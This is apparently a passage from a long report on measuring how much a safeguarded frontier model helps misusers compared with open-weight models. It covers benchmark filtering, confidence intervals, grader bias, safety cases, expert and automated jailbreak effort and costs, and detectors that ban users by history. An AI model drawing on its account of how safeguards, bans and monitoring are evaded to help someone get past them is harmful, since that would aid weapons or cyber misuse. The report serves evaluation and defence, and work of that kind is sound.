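The tools a company connects to its model may be harder to replace. They can include private databases, specialised software or a long-term memory of the user's project. An adversary can't download these tools along with the model's weights, but may be able to benefit from them through the company's service.

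Models with similar overall scores can also have different strengths. Brown and colleagues describe an unrestricted model that knows more than any other but loses track of long tasks. An adversary who had it might still gain from a safeguarded model that was weaker overall but better at sustained reasoning. An open-weight model may also have caught up in only some subjects. GLM-5.2, for example, matched Claude Opus 4.8 on science questions but not at rewriting software. An adversary who had GLM-5.2 would probably gain little from Opus 4.8 on science questions, but might gain a good deal on programming work that Opus 4.8 had no reason to refuse.

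## How to design and score a fair comparison

A fair comparison starts with tasks on which the two kinds of model can produce different results. Brown and colleagues set three criteria for suitable tasks and built their fifty biology questions to meet them:

- The weaker unaligned model does no better on the task than guessing.
- The stronger aligned model refuses the task when someone asks directly.
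- A strong model without safeguards can do the task.

Without the second criterion, an adversary could get the answer just by asking, and the test would not measure the safeguards. The third rules out impossible tasks. If a question has no right answer, every model fails it, and an evaluator could wrongly credit the safeguards for the failure.

### From 4,800 candidate questions to fifty

Brown and colleagues started from WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge relevant to weapons. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to rewrite these as more harmful questions on the same topics, and it complied thousands of times. They then applied a filter for each criterion.

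| Filter | What a question had to pass | Questions left | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4.1 wrote it | 4,800 | – |
| Answerable | DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 all chose the same answer | 4,042 | 84% |
| Refused | Claude Sonnet (3.5 or 3.7) refused it | 1,227 | 30% |
| Hard | Two weak models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, got it wrong in at least four of five runs | 50 | 4% |

The paper's appendix gives a different count, 7,500 candidates written over three rounds. Of these, 57 passed, and the researchers then dropped the seven most similar. By either count, only about one candidate in a hundred met all three criteria.

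Older question sets usually fail one of the first two criteria. Models seldom refuse WMDP's questions, and HarmBench's are too easy. Brown and colleagues also tried starting from difficult mathematics questions and from the requests in standard refusal tests, but neither source produced any questions that were both hard enough and refused.

The fifty questions seem to measure biological ability. Across ten models that rarely refuse, scores on them closely tracked a combined measure of performance on several biology tests, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 means identical rankings). For WMDP's own biology questions, the correlation was 0.11. Ten models are too few to estimate the lower figure precisely, but the difference is large.

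### Scores with direct requests and under attack

The table shows the share of the fifty questions that each strong model answered correctly, first when asked directly and then under the most effective of six attacks.

| Model | Asked directly | Under the most effective attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 68.8% |
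| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% |

GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the lowest scores in both columns, but their lead is smaller under attack. GPT-5 scores 76 points below o3-mini with direct requests and 36 points below it under attack.

The results in the second column are probably slightly better than an adversary would achieve. When an evaluator tries six methods and reports the best result, that result is partly due to luck, and an adversary doesn't know in advance which method will do best. An evaluator can remove this bias by choosing the method on one set of tasks and scoring it on another.

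Brown and colleagues also made 15 cybersecurity questions in the same way. The strong models' uplift was smaller on these questions, partly because the models refused fewer of them to begin with. Each question is worth nearly seven points, so this is weak evidence about cybersecurity.

### What the selection builds into the result

Choosing questions that weak models fail guarantees a low baseline. GPT-5's uplift of about 26 points under the most effective attack applies to the 50 questions that researchers picked because Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral couldn't answer them. If GPT-5 added nothing on the other 1,177 refused questions, its average uplift over all 1,227 would be about one point.

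The larger figure is still useful because someone planning an attack needs help with the steps a weak model can't do, and one such step may be enough to stop the whole plan. But the 26 points don't show how common those steps are. An evaluator who publishes how many tasks each filter removed, as Brown and colleagues did, at least lets readers do calculations like the one above.

Chance lowers the baseline further if the evaluator measures it on the same runs used to select the questions. A weak model that gets a question right half the time will fail at least four of five runs about 19% of the time, so some questions within its ability will pass the filter, though it would get half of those right on a new attempt. The baseline therefore has to come from new runs.

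The refusal filter also partly explains Claude's low scores on direct requests, because the researchers kept only questions that Claude Sonnet refused. They didn't use GPT-5 to choose the questions, so its score of 1.3% is better evidence of strong refusal training.

Another problem is that the answer key did not come from an outside authority. Brown and colleagues treated an answer as correct if three models agreed on it, but models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When both models were wrong, random guessing would have led them to the same answer a third of the time. The models agreed substantially more often than that, and the most accurate ones tended to make the most similar errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that four models, one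 from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, all failed the same six of 46 graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's model and the Claude models were often confident in the wrong answers they shared, but the sample was too small to show that they shared more wrong answers than chance would produce.

There is some reason to trust an answer when enough models agree on it. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found only seven on which at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer. In six of those seven, the question or its official answer was at fault. Agreement among only three models is much weaker evidence.

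Even a few wrong answers in the key could matter, because the difficulty filter would concentrate them. Suppose the key was wrong for 1% of the 1,227 refused questions, or about 12. Weak models would usually be marked wrong on these, even when they chose the true answer. Most of the 12 might therefore survive the last filter and make up nearly a quarter of the final fifty. Strong models that gave the key's wrong answers would get credit for them, which would exaggerate their uplift. The correlation with other biology tests suggests that most of the key is correct, but it can't rule out this problem, since the more accurate models are also the most likely to share errors. Specialists could find out by checking the final fifty answers.

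The models used for the answer key also limit which adversary the result describes. The first filter kept only questions on which DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, both open-weight models, gave the accepted answer. Someone who downloaded either model and got it to comply could therefore get the accepted answer to every question in the set. The large uplift from GPT-5 applies to an adversary limited to a much weaker model, such as Qwen2.5-7B, and it disappeared when the researchers used Qwen3-235B as the weak model.

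To test whether a closed model adds anything to the best open-weight model, an evaluator would have to use that open-weight model in the difficulty filter and get the answer key from experts or from a stronger helpful-only model. The same filters can produce question sets for other pairs of models. For example, Brown and colleagues obtained 126 easier questions when they replaced Qwen2.5-7B with a version about a fourteenth of its size. A set built with the best open-weight model goes out of date as soon as a better one appears.

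### The conditions to run

Evaluators have no settled protocol for comparing a weaker unaligned model with a stronger aligned one. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, says consistent practices are only beginning to emerge. NIST took comments on draft guidance until the end of March 2026. A fair comparison needs at least the six conditions below. The results shown are invented, for a set of 200 harmful tasks.

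| Condition | What it shows | Tasks completed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | What the adversary can do without a model | 20 | 10% |
| Weaker model, refusals removed | The baseline for someone with a free download | 50 | 25% |
| Stronger model, asked directly | What a careless adversary gets from it | 6 | 3% |
| Stronger model, under red-teaming | What a skilled adversary gets from it | 70 | 35% |
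| Both models, under red-teaming | What a skilled adversary gets from the pair | 90 | 45% |
| Stronger model without safeguards | Its unrestricted capability | 120 | 60% |

The stronger model scores lower than the internet when asked directly because the model conditions in this example don't include web search. An adversary refused by the model would go back to the search engine. To reflect real use, evaluators should give every group web access, as the human trials did.

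Each condition also needs the same amount of elicitation. In the example, more careful elicitation might raise the weaker model from 25% to 30%. If the pair stayed at 45%, the stronger model's contribution would fall from 20 percentage points to 15.

Token budgets affect the result in the same way, because a model with a larger budget can work longer and correct more of its mistakes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models needed budgets of at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of the tasks in its cyber set. No model finished AISI's simulated attack on a company network with fewer than 30 million tokens. A small budget cuts off the longest tasks first, so a failure may mean only that the model ran out of tokens.

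A tight token limit tends to hold back the stronger model more. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. It estimated the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, that length rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours for one recent model, and from roughly two hours to 14 hours for the leading models. Testing only at the lower budget would have understated the gap between weaker and stronger models.

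This doesn't happen on every test. On a set of healthcare questions, all the models AISI tried stopped improving within the usual budget, perhaps because they couldn't check their own work. On short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the same closed models even when the limit was 20 times higher. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends comparing models at equal budgets over a wide range, which would show whether the gap is still growing when the test ends.

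Two models working together can easily use twice as many tokens as one. If each model may use 10 million tokens when tested alone, the pair should share 10 million. Otherwise, the evaluator may credit the second model with an improvement that extra attempts alone would have brought. Jones and colleagues dealt with a related problem by putting single models through the same multi-step procedure as their pairs.

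The baseline should be a specific open-weight model, listed with the date on which it was the best available. CAISI does something like this when it plots American and Chinese models by ability and date as of GLM-5.2's release, with a 95% interval around each estimate. The evaluator must also remove the weaker model's refusals. When Brown and colleagues paired the open-weight Kimi K2 with Gemini 2.5, the two together scored 83%, which was 33 points more than Kimi K2 alone. But Kimi K2's own score was low partly because it refused some of the questions.

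Keeping the tasks private also helps, since a model may have seen public ones in training. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but when CAISI ran its own unpublished software test, it found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Brown and colleagues give their questions only to approved researchers, mainly because the content is dangerous, but this also helps keep the questions out of training data.

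Finally, the evaluator should count technical failures separately from refusals, filter blocks and wrong answers. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counted connection errors as refusals, so an unreliable service would have looked safer. Separate counts also expose inconsistencies. Brown and colleagues write that o3 refused over 90% of their questions but report that it answered 31.3% correctly when asked directly. If refusals count as failures, the two figures can't both describe the same run.

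### Scoring the example

Four subtractions and a division turn the six success rates into answers about the two models. The gap in unrestricted capability is

60% − 25% = 35 points

This is how much an adversary would gain by replacing the weaker model with a stolen, unprotected copy of the stronger one. With the safeguards in place, a skilled adversary who had to choose one model would gain much less from the stronger one:

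35% − 25% = 10 points

An adversary can have both, however, and the stronger model's contribution to the pair is

45% − 25% = 20 points

To see how much of the stronger model's advantage gets past its safeguards, the evaluator divides this contribution by the gap in unrestricted capability:

share of the gap recovered = (success with both − success with the weaker model) / (success with the unprotected stronger model − success with the weaker model)

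In the example, the share is 20/35, or 57%. The safeguards still keep the remaining 15 points, from 45% to 60%, from a skilled adversary who has both models. An evaluator who tested the stronger model alone would have calculated 10/35, or 29%, and overestimated how much the safeguards held back.

The formula has the same form as "performance gap recovered", which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023 to measure how much of a strong model's ability survives when a weaker model supplies its training labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out their measure. The 40% that Kaunismaa and colleagues report for chemistry is also a share of a capability gap.

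Dividing by the gap makes the share unreliable when the gap is small. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) notes that the ratio is invalid if the weak model outscores the strong one. In a test with 200 tasks, a gap of three percentage points is six tasks, so three lucky successes can move the share from 0% to 50%. The share can also exceed 100%, because two models with different strengths may achieve more together than the stronger one does without safeguards.

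A share also doesn't show the size of the gap. Suppose a new open-weight model scores 50% on the same tasks and the pair reaches 56%. The share is then 6/10, or 60%, slightly higher than before, although the stronger model now adds only six points. A developer deciding how much to spend on safeguards needs both the share and the number of points added, while someone concerned with the overall danger needs the pair's total success rate, which has risen from 45% to 56%.

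### How many tasks a comparison needs

The 200 tasks stand for a much larger number that the evaluator could have chosen, and a different selection would have given somewhat different results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas for this uncertainty. If two conditions use independent samples of n tasks, and their success rates are p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is

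SE = √[ (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n ]

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For the stronger model's contribution to the pair, p₁ is 0.45 and p₂ is 0.25:

1.96 × √[ (0.2475 + 0.1875) / 200 ] ≈ 0.09

The contribution is therefore 20 points, plus or minus 9. With 50 tasks, the margin of error doubles to 18, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks.

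| Result in the example | Estimate | Margin with 200 tasks | Margin with 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the pair | 20 points | ±9 | ±18 |
| Advantage of the stronger model alone | 10 points | ±9 | ±18 |
| Share of the gap recovered | 57% | ±24 | ±48 |

With 50 tasks, the evaluator could not tell whether an adversary who had to choose one model would do better with the stronger or the weaker one. The stronger model's contribution to the pair might be anywhere from 2 to 38 points. Even with 200 tasks, the share of the gap is uncertain because it is calculated from three success rates, each with its own error.

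An evaluator can narrow these margins without adding tasks by giving every condition the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. Suppose the pair and the weaker model both complete 45 tasks, only the pair completes another 45, and only the weaker model completes another 5. The contribution is still 20 points, but the margin falls from 9 points to about 6. Miller recommends this paired analysis whenever two models answer the same questions, since the same questions tend to be hard for both.

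The same approach shows how many tasks to prepare. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the evaluator needs about

n = 7.85 × v / δ²

where v is the variance of the difference between the two conditions on a single task. In the paired example v is 0.21, so detecting a 10-point difference would take about 165 tasks and a 5-point difference about 660. Repeated attempts help too. In one of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions can detect a difference of 13.2 points if each model answers once, and 7.5 points if each answers ten times. But repetition can't compensate for a poor selection of tasks, because it only measures more precisely how the models do on the ones already chosen.

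These calculations assume that the tasks are independent, and harmful tasks often aren't. Ten questions about one laboratory procedure may all depend on the same piece of knowledge. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors reported in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

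The margins that Brown and colleagues report also look too small. They report a margin of 2.2 points for GPT-5's score of 50.6%. With fifty questions and five runs of each, Miller's formulas give a standard error of roughly five to seven points, depending on how consistently the model gets the same questions right. The published margin probably covers only the variation between runs. A 95% interval of up to 14 points on either side would still leave GPT-5 well above the 25% expected from guessing, so the main finding holds. But the four-point gap between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet under attack is too small to rank them.

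The standard formula for the margin of error is least reliable where safeguards work best. If a model completes none of 50 tasks, the formula gives a margin of zero, though the true success rate could be as high as 7%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions and finds that Bayesian intervals and some other classical methods do much better. For larger studies, a statistical model of the individual questions can often measure the uncertainty more precisely, as NIST showed with 22 language models on three public tests.

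### Grading the answers

Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but they let a model succeed by recognising an answer it couldn't have produced. Open-ended tasks are closer to what an adversary needs, but a person or an automated grader has to judge the answers. The six conditions and 200 tasks in the example would produce 1,200 answers if each task were run once per condition.

The cheapest method is to search each answer for particular words or phrases, such as those models use to refuse. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation* compared a keyword grader with an AI grader on nearly 39,000 responses from 79 models. The keyword grader counted more attacks as successful, but the two graders ranked the models similarly (correlation 0.87). Keyword grading may therefore be good enough to find the least protected model, but it is a poor basis for calculating uplift, which depends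 on the success rates themselves.

AI graders can assess the meaning of an answer, and they work fast enough to mark large tests. AISI largely automates the grading of its open-ended questions, which typically have answers of 100 to 400 words, and combines the results with longer tasks or human trials. But *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) lists known faults in AI graders, namely sensitivity to the wording of instructions and a preference for long answers and for their own output. The preference for their own output could directly distort a comparison if the grader and the stronger model come from the same developer. The paper also cites evidence that a simple grader with a clear marking scheme does as well as more complicated ones.

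Differences between graders can be larger than the effect an evaluator wants to measure. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight AI graders sort the same responses into the same four categories. On the two main sets of responses, the highest compliance rate was 22 to 25 times the lowest. Three small graders caused most of the spread by classing compliant answers as evasive. One of them found no compliance in 900 responses, yet it agreed with the reference grader on 78% of them because most of the responses weren't compliant. An evaluator who checked only the agreement rate would have trusted this grader and declared an unsafe model safe. Bin Safi recommends counting how often a grader uses each category, which requires no extra resources, and reporting the compliance rate alongside the share of requests that the model didn't refuse.

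Graders can also rate useless answers as harmful. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) tested a grader on answers that agreed to help but provided nothing useful. The grader was instructed to treat such answers as harmless, but it gave them an average score of 0.961 on a scale where 1 is fully harmful. Another grader scored some harmful answers lower than irrelevant ones because the harmful answers began with a refusal before complying.

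Errors that affect all conditions equally do limited damage. If a grader accepts a share a of the right answers and a share b of the wrong ones, and the true success rate is p, then

measured rate = b + (a − b) × p

If the grader accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the example's success rates of 25%, 45% and 60% become 30%, 46% and 58%. The stronger model's contribution shrinks from 20 points to 16, but the share of the gap recovered is still 57%, because the contribution and the gap are both multiplied by the same factor (a − b = 0.8), which cancels out.

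Unequal errors are more serious, and attacks make them likely because an answer obtained despite safeguards may sound helpful but leave out what matters. If the grader accepts 25% of the pair's wrong answers but only 10% of the wrong answers in the other conditions, the pair's measured rate rises to 54%. With the same models, the contribution then appears to be 24 points and the share of the gap 87%.

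Experts can find such errors, but having them mark every answer is rarely practical. Instead, they can mark a random sample from each condition, without knowing which condition an answer came from. The evaluator can then estimate a and b separately for each condition and correct the AI grader's results. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical framework for assessing graders and their biases. The correction adds uncertainty. If experts mark 50 of the pair's answers as wrong and the grader had accepted 10 of them, the true value of b could be anywhere between about 10% and 33%.

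## How effort, detection and cost change the comparison

A model's success rate in a test doesn't measure how often people will misuse it. The evaluator gives the model a task, keeps the account open and lets the model work until the budget runs out. A real adversary has to find a way past the safeguards, find another when the company closes the first, and avoid being banned or reported to the police, and some people who could succeed will give up before they do.

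In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route for an attacker. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. But AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders monitored the network, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's caution that a real attacker would also have to get into the network, deal with safeguards and monitoring, and avoid or outpace any security team. The perfect score therefore measures unrestricted capability,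 and AISI did not test how much the models would help a human attacker.

### From a success rate to expected misuse

A rough estimate of misuse multiplies three quantities:

expected successes = would-be misusers × share who persist × success rate of those who persist

Take 1,000 people who want help with the same harmful task. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Model | Share who persist | Success rate of those who persist | Expected successes |
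|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger aligned model | 50% | 10% | 50 |
| Stronger aligned model, better safeguards | 30% | 10% | 30 |
| Weaker unaligned model | 100% | 4% | 40 |

A test of ability would show the stronger model ahead by 10% to 4% in both cases. But the stronger model leads to more misuse only if more than 40% of people persist with it, because 40% of 10% is 4%.

The table counts no successes from people who give up on the stronger model, but some of them will turn to the weaker one. If they all do, the total is 70 successes with the ordinary safeguards (50 from the 500 who persist and 20 from the 500 who switch) and 58 with the better ones. The better safeguards then prevent 12 successes rather than 20. Without the stronger model, there would still be 40 successes.

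The weaker model's persistence rate of 100% is also generous. If 300 of the 1,000 people can't get it working, its successes fall from 40 to 28, slightly fewer than for the stronger model with better safeguards. The people who persist are probably more capable than those who leave, so stricter safeguards may drive away mostly people who would have failed anyway. In that case, the success rate among the remaining people would rise above 10%, and the number of successes would fall by less than the table suggests.

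### A safety case based on the effort of evasion

The share who persist is the hardest of these numbers to find. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate its effect from red-teaming. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. In the paper's example, an imaginary developer wants to show that an assistant with safeguards adds less than a set amount of expected harm. The example covers only novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An "attempt" means more than two weeks of work towards large-scale harm.

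The developer first asks experts on the threat to write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers then try to get the protected assistant to fulfil them. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected assistant would give). For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent evading safeguards.

The developer needs to handle bans separately, because a red-teamer who keeps losing accounts spends less time testing everything else. In the main test, the developer tells red-teamers when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty to their score. A second red team estimates the penalty by testing how hard it is to return after a ban. Experts adjust that estimate for illegal methods that red-teamers can't use. The developer then combines the individual curves into one and extrapolates it.

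The next step is an uplift model, which converts hours into risk. For any version of the assistant, the expected yearly damage is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the average damage from a success, p(t) is the chance that someone who invests time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how much time novices are willing to invest. The assistant's uplift is the value of R with the protected assistant minus its value without the assistant. (The paper's formula for the second value contains the curve for the unprotected assistant, apparently by mistake.)

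Safeguards enter through p(t). If a novice sends Q requests a day and evading safeguards for r requests takes a total of E(r) days, then

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

With safeguards, the novice reaches the same chance of success as before, but later, which can explain the numbers in the invented example. Suppose the unprotected assistant gives a novice a 10% chance of success after 40 days and 80 requests, and no chance before that. If safeguards add 20 days, he needs 60 days, and half of the 1,000 people are willing to spend that long. If better safeguards add 60 days, he needs 100, and only 30% are willing. Expected successes fall from 50 to 30, although the assistant's ability hasn't changed.

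Most of the inputs are expert judgements.

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Experts' estimate |
| Damage per success | Experts' estimate |
| Time that novices will invest | Experts' estimate |
| Chance of success without the assistant | Experts' estimate |
| Chance of success with the unprotected assistant | Experts' estimate, informed by capability tests |
| Requests per day | Experts' estimate, informed by capability tests |
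| Time needed to evade safeguards | Red-team measurements, extrapolated, with some judgement about bans |

Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and advise caution wherever a conclusion depends on its details. Comparing two AI models requires fewer guesses than estimating total damage. If the number of attempts and the damage per success are the same for both AI models, they cancel out of the ratio of expected damage. The ratio then depends on how quickly each AI model raises the chance of success and how long people keep trying.

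The uplift model also depends on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues say some of them are false, but think a developer can make them all conservative. One is that the number of attempts stays fixed. A reader of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a LessWrong post about a similar method, objected in the comments that attacks could multiply if they became very profitable, and that defenders losing a lot of money would respond. This objection matters more for fraud and ransomware than for attacks without a financial motive.

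Another assumption is that an assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. This accounts for the delay a ban causes, but not for fear of the police. Someone willing to spend another month on a project may abandon it after one warning that a company has noticed him. The risk model would then understate the effect of safeguards on a closed service, because it leaves out a deterrent that a private copy of an open-weight model lacks.

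The weaker model affects the chance that someone succeeds without the assistant, so the developer has to re-estimate that chance whenever a better open-weight model appears.

### Updating the estimate after release

More people attack a model after its release than before, and one of them may find a weakness that the red team missed. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep the red team working throughout deployment, with access to any jailbreaks that novices could find or buy. The developer recalculates the risk as the results come in. If the estimate is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

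Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the limit because novices still needed time to carry out the rest of the project, so a one-month response would be fast enough. The one-month figure is arbitrary, and they leave open what to do about harms that need only a few requests or a few days.

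Cyberattacks may be such a case. If GPT-6.2 Astra can finish a simulated intrusion in 15 hours, a developer that takes a month to respond could be hundreds of hours too late. In laboratory biology, the months of manual work that hold novices back also give the developer time to act.

The developer of an open-weight model can keep measuring the risk but can't respond by restricting access. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which summarises the paper, mentions other ways to argue that a release is acceptable, such as showing that the model lacks the ability to do serious harm or preparing society to withstand it. Both kinds of developer can use those arguments.

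### How much effort safeguards now demand

AISI measured how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak that defeated the protections against biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. The time rose from 10 minutes for the first model to more than seven hours for the second. The experts used an already public weakness against the first model but had to develop a new attack for the second. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer.

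These two models don't represent the whole market. Among systems released at around the same time, AISI found some that could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks and others that took specialists many hours to break. Protection also varied by subject, with biology among the best defended. The strength of safeguards seemed to depend mainly on how much work the developer had put into them. A model's score on difficult science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks, so a more capable model isn't necessarily better protected.

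Safeguards against cyber misuse have since become harder to defeat on at least some models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for testing. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

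FAR.AI measured the effort needed to jailbreak a model in dollars. It ran 1,500 attacks built from publicly documented techniques against each of four closed models, and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which it reports as a cost above $14,200.

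That last figure is a lower limit for one method of searching. It shows that someone who relies on published techniques will do much better with Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro than with the other two. Experts like AISI's might still need no more than a day or two, since they can invent attacks that are not yet public. FAR.AI points out that an adversary refused by one company can go to another, so the help he can get may depend on the least protected of the strong models.

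Hours of expert work measure the effort needed to find a jailbreak, but using one can take much less. If someone shares a jailbreak that took seven hours to find, thousands of people may be able to use it until the company responds. Automation could also make jailbreaks easier to find. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so expert hours from earlier tests may overstate the effort a well-equipped adversary needs now.

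Companies try to limit how long a jailbreak keeps working. OpenAI writes in its system card for GPT-5.6 that it reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes the weakness and tests again, and that it used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. An adversary whose project lasts months may have to find a new jailbreak several times.

OpenAI also argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, with safeguards at each. If a project has five steps and an adversary has an independent 60% chance of getting help with each, he has only about an 8% chance of getting help with all five. But the chances are not independent if one universal jailbreak works for every step. If he has a 60% chance of finding such a jailbreak, he also has a 60% chance of getting all the help he needs. AISI reports that the answers it obtained with a universal jailbreak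 were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, so an expert may avoid most of the loss in accuracy that cruder jailbreaks cause.

### Judging a user's whole history

A company can also look for harmful users instead of harmful requests, since each request behind a harmful project may look ordinary on its own. Brown and colleagues tested a detector that stores up to 30 of a user's most suspicious past requests and evaluates them together. If the detector finds a pattern of misuse, the service blocks the user.

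They measured the detector's performance by AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen harmful user a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Judging the history raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B, the larger of two classifiers, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller one they had trained for the task.

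An AUC of 0.86 still leaves a company with many false alarms. If the scores of harmful and harmless users follow bell curves of equal width, a detector set to flag 5% of harmless users would catch about 19% of harmful ones at an AUC of 0.71 and 45% at 0.86. On a service with a million users, 100 of them harmful, the better detector would flag 45 harmful users and about 50,000 harmless ones. The company could hardly ban them all, but it could have staff review the most suspicious cases, or apply the detector only to people who ask about sensitive subjects.

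This experiment simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 requests and gave the defender examples of the kind of attack to expect. Brown and colleagues also assume that the company can trace all of a user's requests to one person. Even so, an adversary who adapted to the detector could greatly increase false alarms for every classifier tested. The gain from 0.71 to 0.86 is good evidence that a user's history helps detect misuse, but weak evidence of how many real misusers a company would catch.

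Detection doesn't have to be very reliable to affect a long project. If an adversary has a 5% chance of being banned each week, and the weeks are independent, he has only a 54% chance of lasting twelve weeks. The same detector hardly affects a task that takes one afternoon.

### The cost of privacy

An adversary who runs an open-weight model on his own hardware can escape monitoring and bans, but the most capable models tend to be large. A model with 700 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 700 gigabytes, which would not fit on eight graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Buying eight would cost far more than the $30,000 available to a novice in the safety case. He could run a smaller model on an ordinary computer, but he would give up more capability.

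Renting hardware or using a company that hosts open-weight models is much cheaper, and open-weight models already cost less per run than closed models of similar capability. But the user then depends on a supplier again, which has his payment details and may keep records or enforce its own rules. An evaluator who assumes that the weaker model is private, fast, cheap and as capable as the best open-weight release is assuming a combination that few individuals can get.

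Setting up a large model also takes some skill, even if someone else has already removed its refusals. No trial has measured how many novices would manage this, so the persistence rate for the weaker model is as much a guess as the rate for the stronger one.

### Which adversary favours which model

Publicly known cases of misuse mostly involve closed models. Brown and colleagues cite a person who asked ChatGPT a series of questions, each unremarkable on its own, before detonating a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. One person died and seven were injured. They also describe people who used commercial models at each stage of applying for jobs under false identities. These cases show that some misusers choose a familiar commercial service, but not that most do, because companies detect and report misuse of their own services, while misuse of a private copy usually leaves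 nothing for anyone to report.

The evidence suggests that a weaker unaligned model helps novices more than a well-protected strong one when the request is openly harmful. GPT-5 refused nearly all such requests in Brown and colleagues' test, and novices are unlikely to match the experts who spend hours getting past refusals. But novices may do even better with a strong model that has poor safeguards, such as either of the two whose safeguards FAR.AI defeated for under $300. For help that safeguards aren't meant to block, novices have good reason to use the strongest model they can get.

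Skilled individuals have more use for the stronger model. Spending six or seven hours getting past its safeguards adds little to a project that lasts weeks, and can bring answers that a small open-weight model can't give. But defeating safeguards is a separate skill, which a trained biologist or programmer may not have. They would also risk a ban or a police report for an advantage that can disappear if their open-weight model is good enough, as GPT-5's advantage over Qwen3-235B did. Their best choice probably depends on the task, with the stronger model more attractive for long cyberattacks, where the gap in ability is wider. They are also well placed to use both models.

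Well-resourced groups can afford the hardware to run the largest open-weight models privately and can hire people to retrain them, which favours the weaker model if secrecy matters most. But money doesn't easily close the gap in ability. OpenAI tried to match the extra training a well-funded adversary could give gpt-oss, and this barely improved the model's cyber skills. Brown and colleagues also cite Anthropic's November 2025 report on disrupting what it called the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber-espionage campaign. The campaign suggests that some organised attackers will risk detection to use a closed model.

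That is a single example, and the safety case doesn't help here because it covers only novices. A group with enough resources might also try to steal the stronger model's weights, and the developer's computer security matters more than its classifiers against such a group.

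## The argument that a release adds little if the help is already available

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, or how strictly to protect a closed model, often compares the model with what adversaries already have. The reasoning runs as follows:

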